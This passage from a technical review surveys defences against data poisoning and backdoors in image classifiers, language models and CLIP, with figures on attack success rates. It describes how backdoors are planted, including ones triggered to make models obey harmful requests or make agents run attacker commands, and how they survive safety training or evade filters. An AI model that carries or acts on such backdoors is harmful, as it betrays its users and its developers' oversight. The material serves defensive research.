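### Where META-SIFT fails

META-SIFT assumes that less than half of each class is poisoned. When Zeng and colleagues poisoned half of the images in the affected classes, between 12% and 32% of the images META-SIFT selected from those classes were poisoned. They consider such an attack impractical because the attacker would have to control so much of the data.

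That is true of an attack on half of a whole dataset, but a dirty-label attacker can poison half of a single class with far fewer images. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who relabels images as "cat" needs about 5,000 of them to match the number of clean cat images, or about 10% of the dataset. On CIFAR-100, each class has only 500 images, so the attacker needs about 1%. On ImageNet-1K, with 1,000 classes, about 0.1% is enough. A poisoning rate of 5%, the usual choice in tests, would therefore violate the assumption on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. This may be why META-SIFT did so badly on CIFAR-100 in the 2025 survey, but it doesn't explain why META-SIFT did well on ImageNet-1K in the same survey.

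The selection also becomes less reliable as it grows. Zeng and colleagues consider it reliable for about 5% of the dataset, which is the amount of clean data that Neural Attention Distillation assumes on CIFAR-10. The limit depends on the attack. On the traffic signs, META-SIFT could select about 4,000 clean images before its precision fell when the attacker had only changed labels, but about 2,000 under Narcissus.

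Because META-SIFT concentrates on the images most likely to be clean, the bottom of its ranking is a poor guide to which images are poisoned. Han and colleagues used it to filter CIFAR-10, discarding the 1,000 lowest-ranked images. This removed at most 105 of 500 poisoned images on average. Discarding 1,000 images at random would have removed about ten, so the ranking helped, but most of the poisoned images stayed in the training set. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* adds that a defender using META-SIFT to identify poisoned images should ideally know the poisoning rate, and must otherwise guess the threshold.

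Zeng and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks that add faint noise to poisoned images so that a model trained on clean data predicts their labels. The noise lowered the images' average loss from 5.135 to 0.0015, but the 1,000 selected images were still clean. A second version aimed at the networks that compute the weights also failed.

For Narcissus, this was hardly a test of the defence, because the noise also reduced the attack's ASR from 100% to below 10%. The BadNets attack kept an ASR of about 90%, so its failure to get past META-SIFT is more informative. That failure is also hard to reconcile with the principle behind the method, since the clean images no longer predict these poisoned images badly. Part of the reason may be that the defender keeps only 100 images labelled "dog", so a poisoned image needs a higher weight than almost all of the clean ones to be selected.

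The later *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) also selects clean images from poisoned data, but for a defender who adapts a pretrained network to a new task. Its method selected 1% of each class, and the selection was entirely clean in 212 of 225 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate. The attacker had poisoned 10% to 30% of the target class. In the other 13 combinations, the selection included poisoned images, and a defender would have no direct way to notice.

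### Checking labels against an image-text model

META-SIFT learns only from the poisoned data. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds an outside model, CLIP, which was trained on about 400 million images paired with text. CLIP can classify images using only the class names, without training on the task. Because it wasn't trained on the defender's dataset, it could not have learned the link between that dataset's trigger and the target label.

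The defender first trains an ordinary model on the poisoned data for five passes. Both models then give every training image a score:

> score = − log (probability that the model gives to the image's label)

If CLIP gives a stamped truck a 1% probability of being a cat, the score for the label "cat" is 4.6. If it gives a real cat a 90% probability of being a cat, the score is 0.1. A high score therefore suggests that the label is wrong.

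CLIP's score doesn't reveal clean-label poison, because the labels are correct. The defender finds these images with the trained model, which learns the trigger quickly and so gives them unusually low scores. The clean subset excludes any image whose score is in the highest fifth for CLIP or the lowest fifth for the trained model. This keeps about 70% of the dataset, and the sorting takes about a minute on CIFAR-10.

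The two scores complement each other. In Xu and colleagues' complete defence, which builds on this sorting, the model relearns the clean subset and unlearns the most suspicious images. With only CLIP's scores, the average ASR was 46.4% against clean-label attacks. With only the trained model's scores, it was 57.7% against a group of attacks that includes WaNet and the input-aware attack. With both, the average was at most 0.3% for every group.

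They also tested four existing defences with the clean subset against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many of these attacks each defence reduced to an ASR of 20% or less.

| Defence | 5% known to be clean | Clean subset of a tenth of the poisoned data | Clean subset of all the poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 8 | 9 | 10 |
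| I-BAU | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Mode connectivity repair | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Total, out of 44 | 23 | 25 | 35 |

Most of the rise from 23 to 35 comes from having more images, so it doesn't show that images sorted by CLIP are better than trusted ones. The subset in the last column contains about 35,000 images, compared with 2,500 in the first. When the defender could sort only a tenth of the data, the subset contained roughly 3,500 images and the total was 25. Half of the rise comes from mode connectivity repair alone, which also improved greatly with more clean data in Li and colleagues' tests.

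A defender who has CLIP but no trusted images can run clean-set defences about as successfully as one with a 5% clean set, and sometimes much more successfully. There are exceptions, such as I-BAU against GCB, an attack that changes only labels. I-BAU reduced the ASR to 12.8% with trusted images but left it at 86.4% with the large subset.

### What the outside model has to know

The defender no longer needs trusted images but does need a trustworthy model that is familiar with the task. Xu and colleagues tested their complete defence on 17 datasets, against three attacks on each. It failed outright only on SVHN, a set of photographed digits, where CLIP classified just 13.4% of images correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing. After the defence, the colour-reducing attack BPP still had an ASR of 100%. A version of CLIP trained on different data classified 38.8% correctly and reduced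 the ASR to 2.6%.

CLIP doesn't have to be very accurate if its mistakes are reasonable. The defence still kept every ASR at or below 5% when random noise added to CLIP's answers cut its accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 11.6%. That is far better than the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes. However, clean accuracy fell as CLIP became less accurate.

The problem would be more serious for a hospital, because ordinary CLIP is poor at classifying medical images. On PCAM, a medical benchmark with two classes, its accuracy was 52.3%, and the defence left an ASR of 69.5%. With a version of CLIP adapted to medical literature, accuracy was 62.7% and the defence reduced the ASR to 6.1%. The hospital can measure such a model's accuracy only by testing it on some correctly labelled scans, so it may still need a few trusted images.

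CLIP could itself contain a backdoor, since its developers also train it on images from the web. Xu and colleagues tried this with the BadNets trigger in three versions:

- CLIP's backdoor had a different trigger from the one in the poisoned dataset.
- It had the same trigger but a different target label.
- It had the same trigger and the same target label.

The attack success rate was at most 0.6% in all three cases, both for the trigger in the dataset and for the one in CLIP. In the last case, CLIP's predictions would match the false labels, but the trained model's unusually low scores can still expose the poisoned images. This depends on the trigger being easy to learn, as a fixed patch is. An attacker who planted a harder trigger in both the dataset and CLIP could probably get more poisoned images past the sorting.

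The method has some theoretical support, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Their guarantee assumes that the scores for clean and poisoned images differ, and that the models computing the scores did not train on the images being sorted. In the actual method, one of the two models does train on those images.

### Using confirmed poison as well as clean images

SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, filters the training set with only 22 verified images, 20 clean and two poisoned. For each training image, the defender computes

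> estimated chance of poison = Σ *e*<sup>*τ s*<sub>*j*</sub></sup> · *g*<sub>*j*</sub> / Σ *e*<sup>*τ s*<sub>*j*</sub></sup>

where *s*<sub>*j*</sub> is the image's similarity to verified image *j*, and *g*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The scale *τ* determines how strongly the closest images dominate. The defender removes an image if the result is 0.5 or more.

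An image equally similar to all 22 images gets a value of 2/22, or 0.09. To reach 0.5, each of the two poisoned images must count ten times as much as each clean one. Han and colleagues report *τ* = 13 for one version of their feature network. At that setting, the image's similarity to the poisoned images must be about 0.18 higher than its similarity to the clean ones, on a scale from −1 to 1.

SAGE did best against attacks without a trigger, in which the attacker poisons the training set so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image. In nine such tests on CIFAR-10, each with 500 poisoned images, it found at least 480 of them on average and removed at most 995 images in total. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. On Tiny ImageNet it found only about half of the poisoned images, but this still reduced one attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

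A defender could also draw a clean set from the data that remains after SAGE filtering. If 20 of the remaining 49,000 images were poisoned, 1,000 random images would have about a 67% chance of containing no poison, compared with almost zero before filtering. On Tiny ImageNet the chance would be about 29%. These figures are for attacks without a trigger. ASRs remained high for three of the four backdoor attacks, which suggests that SAGE leaves more of their poison in the data.

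Han and colleagues assume that the verified clean images really are clean and did not test what happens otherwise. The formula suggests that two poisoned images among the 20 "clean" ones would cancel out the two confirmed poisoned images if they resembled other poisoned images just as closely. The estimate could then never reach 0.5, however similar a training image is to the known poison. With one such mistake, detection would still work but would need a larger difference in similarity.

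SAGE uses two clean images from each class, and in the backdoor tests the attacker had poisoned 10% of one class. Even if nobody inspected the images, both from that class would be poisoned only about 1% of the time.

Finding the two confirmed poisoned images is much harder. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an expert who recognised every poisoned image would have to examine about 200 images on average to find two. One who recognised only 14% of them, roughly the annotators' rate for attacks that change only the image, would need to examine about 1,400. At Narcissus's poisoning rate of 0.05%, the numbers rise to 4,000 and nearly 29,000. SAGE is therefore most useful to a defender who already has examples of the poison, for instance from investigating an earlier attack.

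The two examples must also resemble the other poisoned images. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. This would work even if the defender made no mistakes, but Han and colleagues haven't tested it yet. They also warn that features learned from CIFAR-100 may not separate clean and poisoned images in fields such as medical imaging.

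## How does the choice change for language and image-text models?

Researchers designed most of these defences for image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model writes text, and an image-text model such as CLIP matches images with whatever descriptions a user supplies. Both learn from far more data than anyone can inspect.

### No list of targets to search

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each class in turn, but a language model has no classes. The attacker's target could be any behaviour, such as switching to German, insulting the user or obeying a request the model should refuse. A defender would have to guess the behaviour before searching for a trigger that causes it. The trigger may also be a feature of the writing rather than a fixed string. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested one backdoor triggered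 by Shakespearean style and another by a particular sentence structure. For these models, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour.

Most of the difficulty in removing a backdoor is finding the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes a repair for a defender who already knows it. The defender runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger and uses the difference in average internal activations to find a direction associated with the backdoor. The defender then edits the weights of layers 12 to 34 so that they no longer write anything in that direction. This needs no further training and no poisoned data, and it reduced the ASR to 0% for attacks that insert malicious code. The backdoor's direction overlaps with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so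 the edit has to leave four refusal directions unchanged.

Developers of language models usually have some clean data. They first train on web text (pretraining) and then on smaller sets of conversations and tasks (post-training), which they often curate themselves. If the web text is poisoned and the curated data is not, ordinary post-training amounts to fine-tuning on clean data, which is the simplest clean-set defence.

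### A few hundred documents are enough

Studies of image classifiers usually describe an attack by its poisoning rate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that for language models the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the rate. They pretrained 72 models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The larger models were trained on more text, as is usual, so the same 250 documents made up a much smaller share of their training data.

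| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked about equally well at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The pattern was the same when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The ASR depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

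The number of poisoned documents needed may be much higher for more complicated behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes a software agent run an attacker's command. They measured the ASR after clean post-training, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts ran the command. With one kind of trigger, poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset gave an ASR of 20% in a four-billion-parameter model. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005%, the ASR was only 1.4%. Hu and colleagues kept the dataset size fixed, so this doesn't contradict the near-constant count, but it does show that 250 documents aren't enough for every backdoor.

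Even so, these numbers are a serious problem for defences that look for a sizeable group of poisoned examples. The poisoned documents in the 2025 experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were as long, the largest dataset would contain about 155 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones would be one in 620,000. The guarantee for Spectral Signatures would then hold only if the average features of clean and poisoned documents were about 1,900 standard deviations apart, compared with 11 for 250 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 class. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates 1% of the training set, which here would be 1.5 million documents. Even if these included all 250 poisoned documents, the model would then unlearn text that was more than 99.9% clean.

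### Does clean training remove the backdoor?

The best-known early evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024), which fine-tuned backdoors into language models and then applied standard safety training. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), some backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better. The backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models.

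Later results depend on the backdoor and on the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain a backdoored 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or roughly 3.6 billion tokens at that model's standard batch size. The ASR fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) used far less clean text, about 84 million tokens (20,480 sequences of 4,096 tokens), and the backdoors' ASRs did not change.

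Post-training can work better against a backdoor when it targets the same behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the training set had 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90%. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, then deactivated the backdoor.

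Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same collection and got the opposite result. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, their largest model's ASR was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The preference data covers how to answer harmful requests, so training on it probably did little to correct what the model had wrongly learned about which command to run. The final ASR also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. A developer can't assume that routine post-training will remove a backdoor learned from web text.

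### Removing one backdoor by unlearning another

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can train against a different one. Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of several models, including ones that switched the output to French or German, changed its sentiment, put it in capitals or produced a fixed sentence. They removed one backdoor at a time, using the same 20 training steps as in the clean run, except that 1% of the sequences, about 205, contained the known trigger followed by normal text.

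Unlearning with these few sequences often suppressed other backdoors too. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning the German backdoor, or either of the two that changed capitalisation, also removed the French one. The two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of others. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed within about a point of those after clean training.

Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how each removal changes the model's internal activations. Removing one backdoor suppressed another only if it changed the activations in a similar way to removing the other directly. But all eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the model may partly have learned to ignore phrases of that form. When the team replaced one trigger with a row of owl emojis, unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji-triggered backdoor.

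Iwahana and colleagues turned this idea into a defence. The defender plants a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond properly to that trigger. In their main tests, the unknown backdoor made the model answer harmful requests. The defender used 200 examples to plant a dummy backdoor with the same effect and 200 to remove it, along with some ordinary refusals to preserve the model's safety training.

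The table compares the method with three others on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. CROW encourages consistency between the model's layers, while BEEAR searches for internal changes that cause bad answers and trains the model to resist them. The quality score runs from 0 to 10, and the ASRs are percentages.

| Defence | ASR, random string | ASR, Shakespearean style | ASR, sentence structure | Answer quality |
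|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 92.9 | 77.8 | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6 | 87.9 | 24.2 | 5.3–5.4 |
| CROW | 75.8 | 90.9 | 76.8 | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8.1 | 58.6 | 16.2 | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 5.2–5.4 |

The dummy backdoor worked much better than fine-tuning on refusals, but the defender has to know what kind of behaviour the attacker wants. A dummy that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. A defender could plant several dummies for different behaviours, though this would take more compute and might lower the quality of the model's answers.

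Huang and colleagues studied the same procedure in agents that use tools, where an attacker might aim to delete a file or transfer money. Planting a second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56% of 115 runs. In other runs, the old trigger still worked but caused the new backdoor's action. Unlearning the second backdoor then brought the first one's ASR below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. The two backdoors often caused different actions, which seems to conflict with Iwahana and colleagues' result. But the actions may have been similar enough to fit that result, since all of them replaced the user's task with a harmful tool call.

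These defences need only a few hundred trusted examples, but nobody has tested them against an attacker who plans for them. Bouger et al. and Iwahana et al. both note that such an attacker could design a backdoor with different internal effects from the defender's backdoor.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data creates a backdoor. In one experiment, they told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but training on a model's output can pass its behaviour to another copy of the same model. A copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts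 that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

The extra training time doesn't explain this, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps had no effect. The result also isn't limited to hidden habits in lists of numbers:

| Experiment | Measure | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German to "Michael" | 0% | 72.0% |
| Old-fashioned bird names | Answers in a 19th-century manner to "Michael" | 8.1% | 71.9% |
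| Cheating on graded tasks | Harmful or hostile answers under the trigger prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits | Marked 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the digits experiment, the attacker poisoned only images of the digits 0 to 4, adding a mark to each and labelling it "7". The model misclassified nearly all marked test images of those digits, with or without clean data. The clean data made the backdoor spread to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

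Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger ("Michael") always occur together, so either could explain the German habit. Training links the habit to the task because this changes the model least, since the task is a much larger part of the prompt than one name. Ordinary conversation involves no lists of numbers, so the habit doesn't appear there. The clean data contains the same task without the habit, so only the trigger can still explain it.

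In the regression, the share of the habit that appears in ordinary conversation when the trigger is present is

> *L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n*<sub>c</sub>))

where *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is 0.03. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples it is 0.76, close to the measured 72%. With unrelated clean data, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at 0.03.

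The experiments broadly agree with the formula. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to 0%. In the cheating experiment, general instructions gave 9.7% and mathematics problems 6.0%. The formula also implies a minimum amount of poison, and with 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones. The formula doesn't explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes work without clean data.

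The dilution effect requires poisoned and clean examples in the same training set, so it doesn't imply that repairing a model with clean data is dangerous. In a repair, the model has already learned the backdoor, and nothing in the clean data connects the trigger to the attacker's behaviour. The effect is a problem for a defender who tries to make untrusted data safe by mixing it with trusted data, or who tests a supplier's data by training a model on it alone. Such a test could find no backdoor, but one could still form when the defender adds clean examples of the same task.

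Removing the features that distinguish the poisoned examples may prevent this. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all the prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. A defender doesn't know which feature is the trigger, but could standardise templates and remove tags that identify each example's source. Nobody has tested this as a defence. The language experiments also used only small models and fine-tuning, so the effect in pretraining is unknown.

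### Repairing image-text models

CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and it compares their features. A backdoor moves the features of any triggered image towards those of a description the attacker chose. CleanCLIP, a 2023 method from Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, fine-tunes a backdoored model on clean image-text pairs and trains each network separately on altered copies of its own inputs.

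Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, search for the model's weak points without trying to identify the target or rebuild the trigger. For each clean image, the defender:

1. finds a faint change to the whole image that moves its features as far as possible from the original's;
2. finds a 32×32 patch for the centre of the image that does the same;
3. trains the model to give both altered images the features of the original, while keeping the original matched to its description.

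The third step minimises

> *L* = *L*<sub>match</sub> + 0.8 · (1 − cos(*z*<sub>faint</sub>, *z*)) + 0.8 · (1 − cos(*z*<sub>patch</sub>, *z*))

where *L*<sub>match</sub> is CLIP's usual loss for matching images with text, *z* stands for the original image's features, and *z*<sub>faint</sub> and *z*<sub>patch</sub> are those of the altered images. The cosine is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction. GARD resembles I-BAU in alternating between a search for harmful changes and training against them, but it measures harm by the shift in features, so it needs no list of classes for the search.

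Both the patches and the faint changes are necessary. Without the patches, the attack success rate (ASR) of BadCLIP, which uses an optimised patch, stayed at 99.84%. Without the faint changes, the ASR of BadVision, which alters the whole image slightly, was 36.63%.

Wang and colleagues ran GARD on 20,000 labelled ImageNet images, 20 from each class. They ran CleanCLIP on 500,000 image-text pairs from the web and, separately, on the same 20,000 images. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for one of the two CLIP models they tested.

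| Attack | No defence | CleanCLIP, 500,000 pairs | CleanCLIP, 20,000 images | GARD, 20,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.92 | 31.46 | 99.79 | 0.10 |
| Blended | 99.86 | 0.12 | 33.40 | 0.01 |
| SIG | 99.55 | 7.96 | 90.95 | 0.88 |
| BadEncoder | 99.38 | 0.04 | 1.01 | 0.05 |
| BadCLIP | 99.94 | 77.48 | 99.92 | 0.82 |
| BadVision | 99.56 | 18.35 | 80.79 | 0.63 |

GARD also kept the ASR below 1% against all six attacks on the other model, and against two adaptive attacks that Wang and colleagues designed. On the model in the table, average accuracy fell from 60.9% to 59.9% with GARD and to 55.0% with CleanCLIP on 500,000 pairs. Part of GARD's accuracy advantage comes from its data, because the test images were also from ImageNet. Fine-tuning on the same 20,000 images without the two added terms raised accuracy by about two points. On the other model, GARD lowered accuracy by up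 to 6.2 points.

GARD's whole repair took 42.5 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 215 minutes for CleanCLIP. GARD was faster because it used a twenty-fifth of the data, though it took about five times as long per image because it has to search for two harmful changes.

GARD doesn't need clean images of the attacker's target class. When Wang and colleagues removed all 20 of them from the clean set, BadCLIP's attack success rate was 0.03% and accuracy was 60.02%. This is direct evidence that a defence can work when its clean set lacks a class, at least for a method that detects shifts in features.

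The size and purity of the clean set matter much more for these models. With 1,000 clean images, the ASR was 14.62% for BadCLIP and 87.59% for BadVision. With 10,000, it was still 15.91% for BadVision. Adding one poisoned image to the 20,000 clean ones raised the ASR of BadCLIP from 0.82% to 19.03%, and adding two raised it to 68.68%. Two images are 0.01% of the set, whereas the contamination that defeated I-BAU was 0.8%. A random sample of 20,000 examples from the training data would include about 60 poisoned ones at the BadCLIP attack's 0.3% poisoning rate.

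### Filtering the training text

A developer without a reliable clean set can try to filter out the poison before training. Missing poisoned documents is a greater danger here than discarding clean ones. Losing 1% of a web-scale dataset by mistake may be acceptable, but the filter has to leave too few poisoned documents for the attack to work. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few. To get down to 100, a filter would have to catch 60% of 250 poisoned documents, but 99% of 10,000. An attacker who can publish freely on the web can choose the larger number, so Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to find almost all the poison.

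Current filters are far from that level, even on small fine-tuning sets. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on data with 2% poison. Most configurations found no poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding all the poison and flagging nothing else. The poisoned examples were ordinary, relevant text with no harmful content, so the filters had little to detect.

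Filtering by training loss can also fail. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes poison that trains a model to refuse requests it should answer. Discarding the half of the training data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, about the same as discarding half at random. The model had already learned how to refuse, so the poisoned examples probably didn't have unusually high loss.

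*GradSentry* (2026) filters by the gradient of each training example instead. It measures how evenly the gradient spreads over directions and removes examples with an unusually even spread. Because it doesn't look for clusters, it can work when there are few poisoned examples. The paper reports good results across several datasets and attacks, but it tests the method only on fine-tuning, and the method has to compute a separate gradient for every example.

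### Private fine-tuning

DP-SGD limits each example's influence on training and adds noise, so the defender doesn't need to recognise the poisoned examples. But at practical privacy budgets, its formal guarantee covers far fewer than 250 poisoned documents.

DP-SGD can stop more poisoned texts than its formal guarantee covers. In Waheed and colleagues' tests, it worked well against 67 poisoned texts but not against 673, and 250 falls between the two. Those tests used a text classifier, which is too different from a pretrained model to firmly predict whether DP-SGD would stop 250 poisoned texts in one.

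The accuracy loss can be large when the model has to learn something new. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), DP-SGD with *ε* = 4 reduced the ASR to 0% but removed more than half of the improvement expected from fine-tuning. That attack steals private training data through malicious code supplied with the model, the kind of leak differential privacy is designed to prevent, so the result is weaker evidence about poisoned text.

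Noise can also fail completely if applied in the wrong place. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) considers federated training in which the server that combines the participants' updates is dishonest. Adding noise to those updates left the ASR at 100% and substantially reduced performance on ordinary tasks. The noise limited what the server could learn about the participants' data, but the server could still poison the model.
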